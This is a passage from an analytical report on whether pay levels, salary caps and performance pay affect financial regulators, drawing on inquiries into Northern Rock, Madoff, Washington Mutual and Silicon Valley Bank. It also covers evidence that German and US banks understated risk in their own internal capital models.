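| Joined the government in a recession | 5.2 | Joined at other times | 2.9, not significant |

Someone with few colleagues in the same job is harder to rate fairly because managers have few people to compare them with. The economists treat people who joined in a recession as less committed to public service, since they may have only wanted a secure job. People who had given up little pay to join were also more likely to leave than those who had given up a lot, although that test used a small sample.

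Chen and colleagues conclude that regulators with better private options left, and that performance pay can drive out productive people. But exits rose most among people who had earned less than colleagues with similar education and experience, which is partly evidence against their conclusions. If those people were weaker performers, the reform did what its designers wanted. They might instead have been good employees whom managers had overlooked, but the study has no independent measure of job performance. Its evidence that committed people stayed is stronger than its evidence that the best people left.

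### The raise that comes with promotion

An agency can also reward effort through promotion. Kalmenovitz (2019), in *Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, studied 1,914 SEC enforcement attorneys between 2002 and 2017 and linked them to 3,178 lawsuits. He measured each attorney's incentive mainly by the raise that a promotion would bring:

incentive = expected pay after promotion ÷ current pay − 1

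An attorney's incentive was the raise they could expect from a promotion, as a percentage of their current pay. The average was 23 percent, equivalent to going from $130,000 to $160,000. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of incentives raised an attorney's chance of filing a case by 11 percentage points, or 16 percent of the average chance. Attorneys with larger incentives also filed more cases that were complex or alleged serious fraud, so the increase did not come only from easy wins.

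The pattern could have another cause, because the lower-paid attorneys within a grade, who have the most to gain from promotion, may also be newer and keener. Kalmenovitz therefore used the SEC's move to its new pay scale in 2002. The agency rounded each salary up to the next step, so some people got slightly bigger raises than others for reasons unrelated to their work. Attorneys who got bigger raises had less to gain from promotion, and they filed fewer cases.

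This is a clever test, but the differences in pay were small. According to GAO, a step was worth 1.47 percent of pay a few years later, so if the steps were similar in 2002, rounding could have changed a salary by little more than that. Such a small sum is unlikely to have had much effect on how hard a lawyer worked. The test also covers only a small part of the sample.

If Kalmenovitz is right, a raise can weaken incentives when only lower-paid staff receive it. Raising both salaries in the example by 10 percent leaves the incentive at 23 percent, but raising only the lower one, from $130,000 to $143,000, cuts it to 12 percent. The smaller gap might still be worth accepting if junior staff were leaving in large numbers. An agency can reward lawsuits more easily than an examiner's private warnings to a bank.

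### Staff who have reached the maximum salary

A maximum salary limits what performance pay or promotion can offer. In 2006, four years after the SEC's pay rise, its attorneys earned an average of $124,379 in base pay, 98 percent of the maximum for their range. GAO found that the SEC's merit raises went up to 4.41 percent, or three steps. The average attorney had room for about 2.1 percent, enough for only one step. GAO also found that the agency had no written criteria for deciding who deserved which raise. It had given a 2.1 percent increase to everyone, including the few people whose work it rated unacceptable.

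In a preliminary draft, *When There's A Cap on SEC Pay*, Au, Barnes and Tremblay (2023) argue that SEC employees put in less effort once they reach the maximum salary and that companies take advantage. For 2015 to 2021, they calculated the share of SEC employees within 100 miles of each company's headquarters who earned the maximum. Across the SEC, between 5 and 9 percent of employees in their data earned that much. Where the share was higher, the SEC detected less misconduct and more of its employees left. Local companies also reported higher profits, by 1.0 to 1.6 percent of their assets for a typical difference in the share.

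The three researchers treat the cap as an outside influence because national politics determines it. But the share of an office's staff who reach the cap depends partly on local costs and partly on seniority. The SEC pays more in expensive cities, and in 2018 its supplement was 39.3 percent in San Francisco and 15.36 percent in Salt Lake City. If the maximum were $220,000, an employee with base pay of $160,000 would reach it in San Francisco but earn about $184,600 in Salt Lake City. Companies near offices in expensive cities may differ from other companies for reasons unrelated to the SEC.

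The analysis of detected misconduct makes no adjustment for permanent differences between places. It also faces a problem that affects most studies of enforcement:

misconduct detected = misconduct committed × share caught

Detection might be low because experienced staff deter misconduct, not because they have stopped looking for it. Senior employees are also closer to retirement, which could explain some of the departures.

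The analysis of profits is more careful because it adjusts for differences between counties, states and years, but the effect it finds looks too large. Only about 5 percent of the company records involved a correction to published accounts. If 5 percent of companies were inflating their profits, each would have to add 20 percentage points to its return on assets to raise the average by 1 point. Many more companies might have been inflating profits without getting caught, but the paper does not show that.

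The effect was also strongest in offices where a middling share of staff were at the cap, not where the share was highest. Au and colleagues suggest that offices with the most capped staff also have the most experienced people, who catch more misconduct. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the share of staff at the cap is not a reliable sign of weak oversight. The study provides some evidence that a cap makes people leave, but very little that it makes those who stay less effective.

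### Separating the level, the cap and the structure

Most reforms change several parts of pay together. In 2004, for example, the government raised the maximum salary for its senior executives and replaced their nearly automatic raises with performance pay. About 70 percent of them had been at the old cap, according to Nextgov's *Fed executive salaries shrink* (2006). Chen and colleagues found that exits rose by 39 to 41 percent relative to those of managers at agencies with separate pay systems. A higher cap should have encouraged people to stay, so performance pay alone may have raised exits by more. But the comparison group included managers at the Smithsonian Institution and the US Tax Court, whose job prospects may have been quite different.

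| Case | Level of pay | Cap | Structure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican recruits, 2011 | A third higher at some sites | No change | No change | Abler applicants and more acceptances |
| SEC, 2002 | Higher | Higher | Merit raises | Turnover fell, but had already been falling |
| Nine financial agencies, 1981 to 2006 | No clear change on average | Often wider pay ranges | Merit raises | More exits and more rule-writing |
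| Senior federal executives, 2004 | Not measured separately | Higher | Performance pay | More exits |
| SEC attorneys, 2002 to 2017 | Varied between attorneys | No reform | Larger or smaller raise on promotion | More cases where the raise was larger |
| SEC offices, 2015 to 2021 | No reform | Reached by more staff in some places | No reform | More exits, with doubtful evidence on detection |

Of these cases, only the Mexican experiment changed the level of pay alone. To separate the effect of the cap from that of performance pay, Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz built an economic model of the executives' choices, which they summarised for ProMarket. In the model, a higher cap keeps people in government because they can still earn more there, while raising performance pay alone makes productive people reach the cap sooner and then leave. Raising performance pay by 10 percent and the cap by 9 percent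 would leave the number of departures unchanged and increase effort slightly.

In the model, however, a 1 percent increase in performance pay raises effort by only 0.04 percent, while raising exits by 7.24 percent. Such a small effect on effort is hard to reconcile with the large increase in rule-writing that the same economists later found at the financial agencies. Executives may respond differently from other staff, and their effort in the model is an estimate because nobody could observe it. Or regulators may have shifted their time towards work that managers could count. A manager can easily count the rules a lawyer has drafted, but not the losses avoided because an examiner persuaded a bank to stop making bad loans.

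## What inquiries found about supervisory failures before 2008

When a bank fails or a fraud collapses, auditors and legislators often read the supervisors' files and question the people who wrote them. They can find things that payroll data leave out, such as an examiner's private warning that a manager ignored. If low pay was to blame for a failure, the files should show signs of it, such as examiners who did not understand what they were looking at, experienced staff leaving, posts the agency could not fill, or staff who went easy on a firm that might hire them.

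Four inquiries are especially useful. They cover the FSA and the mortgage lender Northern Rock, the SEC and Bernard Madoff, the OTS and the savings bank Washington Mutual, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. None set out to study pay, so the fact that they don't discuss it proves little. They are much better evidence of what supervisors noticed and what they did next.

### Northern Rock and the FSA

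Northern Rock became Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender by borrowing short-term from other financial institutions instead of relying on customers' deposits. In August 2007 those institutions stopped lending to it, and the bank had to ask the Bank of England for help. Depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, and the government nationalised the bank the following February. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, had its internal auditors review how it had supervised the bank since January 2005.

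Moore (2008) reported in *The blame game* that FSA supervisors held only eight of their regular meetings with Northern Rock in more than two and a half years, with none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Of the seven in 2007, five took place on a single day and two were phone calls. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings over the same part of 2007. The auditors found agendas for five of the eight meetings with Northern Rock, and a typed record of only part of one.

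Until June 2006 the department supervising Northern Rock dealt mainly with insurers. The bank then moved to a team whose only other major firm was an insurance group, and it was not grouped with other deposit-takers until February 2007. In early 2006 an FSA panel had put Northern Rock under the lightest level of supervision and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). Supervisors did not have to give such panels any developed financial analysis, so the panel may not have seen how unusual the bank's funding was.

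Low pay could explain some of these failures. In *UK Financial Services Authority Admits Failings Re Northern Rock* (2008), US Embassy London told Washington that the auditors had found high turnover among the staff supervising the bank and too few people doing the work. The FSA proposed to recruit 100 more staff, according to the Birmingham Post's *FSA admits failings Northern Rock*. Better pay might have kept some of the people who left, or attracted more who understood bank funding.

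But higher pay alone would not have fixed the supervision of Northern Rock. The FSA already had people who understood banks and often met the largest ones, but it had assigned Northern Rock to the wrong team. Three different heads of department were responsible for the bank during the period, partly because the FSA kept reorganising, and none of them had met it since January 2005.

The auditors found no fault with the FSA's approach of setting broad principles and concentrating on the firms it thought riskiest. However, they worked for the FSA and were reviewing how its staff had applied that approach. Executives from leading British banks told US diplomats that the failure was systemic, because the FSA had not moved Northern Rock up its risk scale as the mortgage book grew. The bankers had their own interests too, but the panel's 2006 decision supports their account.

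The FSA also said that acceptable supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome. That may be true of the last few months, but in 2005 or 2006 supervisors would have had time to press for longer-term funding or a larger cash reserve.

### Madoff and the SEC

Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. He claimed to be buying shares and options for his clients but was not making the trades. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) summarises Kotz's findings as the SEC's inspector general. Between 1992 and Madoff's confession in December 2008, the SEC received six substantive complaints and knew of two press articles questioning his returns. It carried out three examinations and two investigations of his investment business without discovering the fraud.

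The SEC could have found it by asking someone other than Madoff whether the trades existed. In the United States, a central depository keeps records of the shares that brokers hold, and the brokers' own regulator collects trading data. SEC staff came close to making this check several times:

- In 1992 they wanted the depository's records but got them from Madoff instead of from the depository.
- In the examination that began in 2004, they drafted a request for independent trading data but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review.
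- In the 2005 examination, a financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades replied that his account showed no activity for the period. The assistant director who received the reply did not follow it up, and the examiners testified that they never saw it.
- In the investigation that began in 2006, staff learned that Madoff had no options positions on a date they had asked about, and took no further steps.

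Inexperience was part of the problem. Kotz described the 2004 and 2005 teams as relatively inexperienced. He said the later enforcement staff failed to appreciate the analysis in the most detailed complaint, which listed about 30 warning signs. The enforcement staff were also confused about basic parts of Madoff's business.

Two SEC offices examined Bernard Madoff's firm using staff from groups with little experience of verifying investment returns. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) found that the agency's investment adviser specialists would have known to check the returns and who held the assets. Nobody asked these specialists for help. Neither team had a branch chief for the whole examination, so junior staff worked unsupervised for long stretches on site. The two offices didn't know they were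 examining the same firm until Madoff told one of them.

The examiners also found Madoff intimidating. He told them he was on the shortlist to become the SEC's next chairman, and became very angry when they asked for documents he did not want to give them. When they reported this to their assistant director, they got no support and were discouraged from pressing him, according to the inspector general's findings, as excerpted in The Rational Walk's *SEC Madoff Failures*. One team feared legal liability if it contacted the funds that invested with him.

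Kotz found no evidence that a financial or other improper connection with Madoff influenced anyone working on the cases. An SEC official who later married Madoff's niece had worked on one of the examinations, but Kotz did not find that the relationship had affected the examination. The regulators do not appear to have traded leniency for jobs.

### The whistleblower's argument for higher pay

Harry Markopolos, a former investment manager who had repeatedly warned the SEC about Madoff, did blame low pay. Markopolos (2009), in *Written Testimony of Harry Markopolos*, complained that the agency "pays peanuts". He wanted base pay of about $200,000 in expensive cities such as New York and Boston, plus bonuses. Each regional office's bonus pool would receive 10 percent of the fines the office brought in, so a $100 million case would add $10 million.

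He had seen the lack of expertise for himself. The SEC inspected his derivatives firm every three years and never sent an examiner who understood derivatives. The teams were young and spent their visits in a conference room checking documents that the firm's compliance officer brought them.

Some of Markopolos's other evidence suggests problems other than pay. He described a senior analyst with more than ten years' experience who applied to the SEC and was willing to accept its salary because she wanted another child and did not want to keep working 70-hour weeks. The agency did not want to hire her, telling her she was overqualified and would probably get frustrated with inspecting paperwork and leave. Markopolos also complained that the SEC measured its offices by how many examinations they completed, which gives examiners a reason to close files with questions unanswered.

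Bonuses based on fines would have a different flaw, because fines tend to be larger once a fraud has grown. An examiner who stopped a fraud early might bring in less in fines than a colleague who caught one years later. Kotz's draft recommendations covered planning, training, checking data with third parties and matching staff to cases, but not pay.

### Washington Mutual and the OTS

Washington Mutual, a savings bank with $188 billion in deposits, became the largest bank failure in US history in September 2008. For its report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations used subpoenaed examination reports and emails and more than two dozen interviews to work out why the bank's regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), had not stopped the bank's risky lending.

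Every year from 2004 to 2008, the examiners identified serious weaknesses in the bank's lending, its risk management, its property appraisals and the securities it issued. They asked for corrections, and the bank promised to make them but didn't. The Office of Thrift Supervision took no enforcement action until the bank was losing billions of dollars. Its two actions in 2008 were informal and private, with few mandatory measures or deadlines.

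The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed a culture of deference to the bank's management, examiners demoralised by a lack of support from their superiors, and a willingness to let short-term profits excuse high risks. Profits were a poor guide to the quality of the loans because rising house prices hid their weaknesses. Thorson (2010), in *Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson*, explained that the crisis started when prices stopped rising and borrowers could no longer refinance loans they couldn't afford. Until then, they could take out a new loan, and the bank recorded no loss. Examiners who saw the danger had to persuade their managers to act against a profitable bank.

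The subcommittee also thought conflicts of interest might have made the OTS less willing to be tough. The agency relied on fees from the firms it supervised, and Washington Mutual paid up to 15 percent of them. The OTS regarded the bank as a "constituent", according to American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs*. The fees created a financial incentive to be lenient, but they affected the agency's budget, not the examiner's salary. Raising salaries could even have strengthened that incentive, since the OTS would have needed more fee income.

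The FDIC, which would have to pay depositors if the bank failed, was also monitoring it. It took a more pessimistic view than the OTS, which resisted and at times impeded its attempts to examine the bank. The two agencies' inspectors general made similar criticisms in their joint report. They also criticised the FDIC, though less than the OTS, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu*.

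OTS examiners found these weaknesses in 2004, four years before the bank failed. Better-paid examiners might have found them sooner or described them more forcefully, but it is hard to see what else they would have added.

### The New York Fed's report on itself

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised several of the largest US banking groups. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why it had missed the crisis and how it could do better. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim had unlimited access on the understanding that his results would stay secret.

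Beim interviewed New York Fed staff about how they worked and did not reconstruct the supervision of any one bank. He concluded that the New York Fed's own culture was the main obstacle. Supervisors deferred too much to banks, looked less hard for problems as a result, and did not follow up forcefully on the ones they found. Staff feared contradicting their bosses, and the search for consensus weakened their findings. One employee told Beim of seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

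Interviews like these can be unreliable because people may find it easier to blame the culture than to admit they did not understand a bank's risks. The law also limited what the Fed could do. Its supervision of banking groups focused on the safety of the banks inside them and relied heavily on other agencies to oversee their other businesses.

Beim's remedies included hiring expert examiners who would ask difficult questions, even if some turned out to be disruptive. Hiring them might require more money. He also proposed judging staff partly on their willingness to speak up, which counting examinations does not measure.

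The New York Fed did hire more experts, but one case suggests that hiring alone was not enough. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with bank compliance experience, joined in 2011 and lost her job after seven months. She said her managers had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman Sachs had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She had secretly recorded some of the meetings. The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it based personnel decisions on performance. The case shows that an agency can recruit the sort of person Beim recommended and still not keep her, though it does not prove that the culture had stayed the same.

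### Which causes pay could have changed

| Agency and case | What supervisors saw | What they did | Main causes identified | Causes pay could plausibly have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSA, Northern Rock | Little, because they rarely met the bank | Lengthened the gap between major reviews | Light supervision, turnover, too few staff, weak management | Turnover and shortage of bank specialists |
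| SEC, Madoff | Detailed complaints and contradictory answers | Asked Madoff and accepted his explanations | Inexperience, poor planning, no independent checks, little support | Some of the inexperience |
| OTS, Washington Mutual | Serious weaknesses every year | Asked for corrections but did not enforce them | Deference, narrow focus, demoralised examiners, possible conflicts of interest | Very little |
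| New York Fed, large banks | Problems that they hesitated to press | Softened findings to reach consensus | Deference and fear of contradicting managers | Shortage of expert examiners |

Higher pay could plausibly have helped in three of the four cases, but the FSA and the SEC also had cheaper remedies. The FSA could have moved Northern Rock to a banking team, and the SEC could have sent its own investment adviser specialists to examine Madoff.

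What better recruits can achieve depends on whether managers act on their findings. In an invented example, examiners recognise 60 percent of serious problems and their managers act on 20 percent of those, so the agency deals with 12 percent of all serious problems (0.6 × 0.2). If higher pay attracts examiners who recognise 90 percent, the agency deals with 18 percent. If it keeps its existing examiners but managers act on 60 percent of what they report, it deals with 36 percent. The OTS resembles this agency. The FSA's trouble with Northern Rock arose at an earlier stage, since its supervisors did not look closely enough to have much to report.

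The inquiries could have missed some effects of pay. Examiners who hope for a bank job are unlikely to tell investigators, and deference to a firm looks similar whether it comes from ambition, admiration or fear of an argument. Low pay might also explain why assertive people had left or never applied. But the Washington Mutual examiners kept reporting problems that their superiors did not act on, which suggests the shortage of assertive people was among the managers.

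### Failures after the pay reforms

The timing also fits the pay explanation poorly. Two of the SEC's three examinations of Madoff, and the more important of its two investigations, came after the 2002 pay rise. Turnover was already low in May 2003, when a hedge fund manager sent the complaint that led to one of those examinations.

The banking regulators had even longer to benefit from being outside the government pay scale. The OTS had been setting its own pay for more than a decade when its examiners began reporting the weaknesses at Washington Mutual. The New York Fed was never on the federal pay scale. In Britain, the FSA was funded by fees from the firms it regulated and was outside the civil service. The record of these agencies suggests that freedom from government pay scales is not enough to produce good supervision.

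However, a pay rise takes time to work. It could not restore the experience the SEC had lost before 2002, and new recruits need years to become fully productive. This delay could explain some of the inexperience in the 2004 examination. It is a much weaker explanation for the failures of the investigation that ran from 2006 to 2008, and it does not explain the OTS's failures.

Another reply is that pay at these agencies never came close to Wall Street's. The US reforms aimed only to match pay at other regulators, while the gap with finance kept growing. On this view, the failure of a small raise is little evidence of what a large one would do. Markopolos made much the same point when he complained about SEC pay seven years after Congress had agreed to raise it.

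This is a fair objection to treating the reforms as a proper test of high pay. But Schwarcz conceded that highly paid people, including those at rating agencies and bond insurers, also missed the risks before 2008. The rating agencies are the weaker example, because the borrowers they rated paid them. Bond insurers and investment banks are better examples. The insurers had promised to pay if the bonds defaulted, so they stood to lose heavily from a mistake, and the SEC relied on the investment banks' own risk models to supervise them. Markopolos himself acknowledged that leaders with financial expertise had not prevented the industry's near-collapse.

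Even so, those firms' mistakes don't prove that talent is useless. Many of their employees earned fees or bonuses on deals long before any losses appeared, so they had less reason to look for trouble than a well-paid supervisor would. The Madoff case offers some evidence that talent helps. Kotz found that many private firms, with no legal power to demand Madoff's records, had looked at the same warning signs as the SEC and decided that investing with him was unwise. These firms probably had more expertise than the SEC's teams, but they also had their own or their clients' money at stake. And they could decline to invest, whereas SEC staff would have had to prove a case against a prominent man.

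### Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 helps show whether this pattern was limited to the years before 2008. The bank served technology companies and had grown very quickly. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and many of its deposits were too large for the FDIC to insure in full. Customers tried to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed within days.

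The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision the following month. It listed the bank's board and managers first among the causes. It also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew, and had done too little to make the bank fix those they identified. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

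As at Washington Mutual, examiners had found many problems and the agency had moved slowly. According to the review, a change in supervisory policy was partly to blame. The Federal Reserve had lowered some standards and encouraged a less assertive approach, and staff felt they needed more evidence before acting. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, highlighted the review's conclusion that this shift had "impeded effective supervision", but noted that the most interesting findings were also the vaguest. A policy change like this can slow examiners down however well they are paid.

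Low pay could more plausibly help explain the finding that supervisors did not appreciate the bank's vulnerabilities. Higher pay might have attracted better examiners, who might have worried sooner about how quickly large depositors could leave. But it did not take a highly paid specialist to understand the risk that the bonds would lose value, since bond prices fall when interest rates rise. The number of supervisors may have mattered more than their pay. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent.

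Signature Bank's failure the same weekend is better evidence for the pay explanation. The FDIC's review found that for years the agency had been unable to adequately staff the team examining the bank, and that some planned reviews were late or never happened. The bank was in New York, where examiners have many other employers to choose from, so higher pay might well have helped fill those posts. But the FDIC also criticised itself for being slow to escalate the problems its examiners had found.

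## Reliance on banks' own risk models

A regulator that cannot measure a firm's risks as well as the firm can may rely on the firm's measurements and check its method, which is cheaper than hiring more experts. Some governments do this with AI developers that test their own models. Banking regulators did it on a large scale in the 2000s, when they let big banks use their own risk estimates to work out how much capital they needed.

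A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks usually prefer to hold less of it, because borrowing more raises the return on each share in good years. Regulators set a minimum that depends on the bank's risk, so a bank that measures its own risk has a reason to find that the risk is low.

### How a default estimate sets a bank's capital

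The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators from the main financial centres, agreed on an international minimum in 1988. Its rules sorted assets into a few groups, each with a fixed risk weight:

required capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

Ordinary company loans had a risk weight of 100 percent, regardless of how risky the company was. A bank could therefore earn more interest by lending to riskier companies without needing more capital.

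The committee's next agreement, Basel II, was meant to fix this. Under its internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a standard formula turns that estimate into a risk weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose in a default.

Suppose a bank lends €10 million to a company without collateral. If the bank estimates the company's probability of default at 0.54 percent, the risk weight is about 76 percent and the bank needs €608,000 of capital. If it estimates 0.38 percent, the weight falls to 65 percent and the requirement to €520,000. The lower estimate cuts the required capital by 14 percent, or lets the bank lend €11.7 million with the original €608,000. Under the fixed weight, the bank would need €800,000 for the €10 million loan.

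Banks needed supervisors' approval to use their own risk models. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes the approval process in Germany, which introduced Basel II in 2007. A bank had to show that it had already used a model internally for at least three years. Supervisors then approved the models for one loan portfolio at a time, and the bank had to check them against actual defaults every year. Many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters.

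Regulators also meant the new approach to require slightly less capital on average, to compensate banks for the cost of adopting it. For the German loans in the study, this intended discount would have lowered the average risk weight from 61.6 to 59 percent.

### German banks before and after the change

Behn, Haselmann and Vig tested whether banks' default estimates stayed accurate once those estimates determined the banks' capital requirements. They used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, mainly from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved these banks' portfolios one at a time, so a bank's estimates determined its capital requirements for some loans but not yet for others.

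Where the estimates did not affect capital, banks predicted that 2.6 percent of loans would default each year, and 2.2 percent did. Where the estimates did affect capital, banks predicted 1.8 percent, but 2.6 percent defaulted.

The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of borrower, so the economists also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default, but the estimates used to set capital requirements were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that were not. Correcting the lower estimates would raise the capital required for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

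Banks also charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, an average of 8.8 percent compared with 7.9 percent. Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that the banks knew the real risk. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because the register does not record interest rates and the economists inferred them from companies' accounts for a small part of the sample.

To see how the estimates became too low, they compared loans made in the year before the reform with loans made in the year after, all in portfolios that used the new approach. By 2009, estimates for the newer loans fell short of actual defaults by 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for the older ones, and by 2010 the difference was 1 point. Loans still under the old approach showed no such difference. Estimates for existing loans also did not change significantly when those loans moved to the new approach.

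So banks may have left out unflattering judgements about new borrowers, such as doubts about the quality of management. They do not appear to have lowered their risk estimates for old loans, which supervisors would probably have noticed. Some of the shortfall could also be unintentional. If three banks put a company's chance of default at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 percent, the most optimistic bank needs the least capital and can offer the cheapest loan. It wins the business, and the register then contains only the lowest estimate, although the average of the three may have been right.

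The errors mattered most for loans that banks reported as very safe, because the Basel formula raises required capital most steeply when the estimated risk of default is low. The economists divided the loans into four equal groups and calculated the capital that actual default rates would have required.

| Reported chance of default | Capital per €100 lent, using banks' estimates | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults |
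|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.1% | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| About 0.1% to 0.4% | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| About 0.4% to 1.1% | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above about 1.1% | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual defaults would have added €34.7 billion to the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

That total is probably too high. Sorting loans by the reported estimate puts some in the safest group only because a bank accidentally underestimated their risk. But accidental errors would also put overestimated loans in the riskiest group, which would tend to push defaults there below the estimates, and defaults exceeded the estimates in that group too. The bias therefore looks real, even if the capital needed for the safest loans would not quite have tripled.

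The approved models ranked borrowers by risk better than the models still awaiting approval did. A supervisor who checked only whether risky companies received higher estimates than safe ones would have found little wrong.

### Different US banks and the same borrower

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared different banks' default estimates for the same syndicated loans, which are large loans shared by several banks. They used confidential data that 15 very large banks, some of them foreign, reported to US regulators on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan in each quarter, they measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median of the banks reporting on it. If three banks estimated a 1.0, 1.5 and 1.8 percent chance of default, their deviations would be −0.5, 0 and +0.3 percentage points.

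Estimates averaged 25 percent below the median at one bank and 69 percent above it at another. Banks with less capital relative to their risk-weighted assets tended to report lower risk. Each percentage-point drop in capital was associated with an estimate about 0.07 points lower. When the economists weighted larger loans more heavily, the gap between banks short of capital and banks with plenty reached about 1 point. Lowering an estimate from 1.5 to 0.8 percent cuts the risk weight from about 90 to 75 percent, which reduces required capital by a sixth.

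Individual banks also reported lower risk estimates when their own capital was lower. This is evidence against the explanation that banks with little capital are simply optimists, who see less risk and so hold less capital against it. The link was stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for loans to private companies, where there is less public information to check the estimate against. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest rates they charged, so these banks were apparently setting rates with information that they left out of their reports. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reports the same findings.

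However, the study compares banks' estimates with each other, not with actual defaults, so the lowest estimates could have been the accurate ones. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when low estimates did not yet reduce the capital they had to hold, although they already had a reason to develop favourable models.

Other research suggests that much of the disagreement between banks is not strategic. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that nine big US banks' risk estimates for the same loans differed widely, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently high or low. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) links differences between lenders partly to their credit models and partly to incentives or private information.

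The German and US studies also differ on which loans banks misreport most. In Germany the bias was largest for the safest borrowers because, according to Behn and colleagues, a small change in a low estimate saves a lot of capital. In the United States the link with bank capital was stronger for riskier borrowers because, according to Plosser and Santos, a high estimate has to change more to save the same amount. Since the same capital formula can account for either pattern, neither is strong evidence of motive. Banks short of capital reported lower risk in both countries, which is better evidence.

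### The SEC and the five investment banks

Basel II relied on supervisors who already had authority over the banks. The SEC regulated the brokerage firms inside Wall Street's investment banks but not the groups that owned them. In 2004 it created a voluntary programme, Consolidated Supervised Entities, to oversee whole groups. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined. Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase also used their own risk models for their brokerages, but the Federal Reserve remained their main supervisor.

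According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), the brokerages could replace the SEC's standard capital rule with a calculation based on mathematical models and scenario tests. In return, each group agreed to let the SEC inspect it, to keep capital of at least 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets, and to have enough cash and other resources to survive a year without unsecured borrowing. The groups accepted these terms because the new method required less capital and because European rules would otherwise have restricted their business in Europe.

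The programme had about 25 staff for the five groups. Roughly 13 were monitors, who worked in teams of three and relied mainly on meetings with each firm and on its financial reports. Another seven were inspectors. In March 2007 the SEC moved responsibility for inspections from another office to the division running the programme, and 18 months later the division had not completed any.

Bear Stearns ran out of money in March 2008, when lenders refused to renew even loans backed by good collateral. JPMorgan Chase bought it with help from the Federal Reserve. According to its own data, Bear Stearns had met the SEC's capital and liquidity requirements the whole time. The inspector general examined how the SEC had overseen it, with help from the finance professor Albert Kyle, and found that:

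- The SEC knew Bear Stearns was building up mortgage securities, at times beyond the firm's own limits, but did not try to limit them.
- The firm's risk managers specialised in exotic derivatives and lacked expertise in mortgages, which were becoming a larger part of the business.
- A proper review of the firm's mortgage models was still unfinished when it collapsed.
- Traders and risk managers used different models, and the risk figures sent to the SEC came from the risk managers' models.
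- The SEC approved four of the five groups before finishing their inspections.
- SEC staff let the firms' internal auditors review risk controls, although the rule required external auditors.

Bear Stearns had assets of about 33 times its shareholders' money, and the programme set no limit on this ratio. Under the standard rule, brokerages could satisfy the SEC by keeping debt below 15 times their net capital. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because the standard limit covered only the brokerage and used a narrower definition of capital, while the 33-to-1 figure covers the whole group. They therefore don't show that the programme let firms double their borrowing. The inspector general did not claim to show that the programme's failings caused Bear Stearns's collapse.

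### Missing expertise or a deliberate choice

In 2006 the SEC's monitors looked into problems at a Bear Stearns subsidiary, and Kyle thought they had identified precisely the kinds of risk that became the subprime mortgage crisis. But they did not make the firm reduce its exposure or test what would happen if the whole market failed. The SEC also did not press the firm to raise more capital before March 2008. Kyle thought the staff had behaved as if they had no mandate to do so while its capital ratio stayed above 10 percent.

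Part of the reason may have been the bargain behind the programme. The SEC offered firms lower capital requirements and a supervisor acceptable to Europe, and in exchange they accepted oversight that they could leave. Cox (2008) said in *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* that this freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme. As the SEC's chairman at the time, he had good reason to blame the law instead of his agency. The division running the programme also had good reason to do so, and it said that the firms' freedom to leave caused tension when the SEC wanted tougher requirements.

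The SEC lacked expertise in one important area. In its liquidity rule, it assumed that a firm could always borrow against good collateral. Bear Stearns had doubted this since at least November 2006, when it was planning for a 60-day crisis and trying to secure committed loans. Better-paid staff might have noticed that the firm's planning was more cautious than the SEC's rule. However, the SEC said no regulatory model for banks or investment banks had considered a complete loss of secured lending, so other regulators had made the same mistake.

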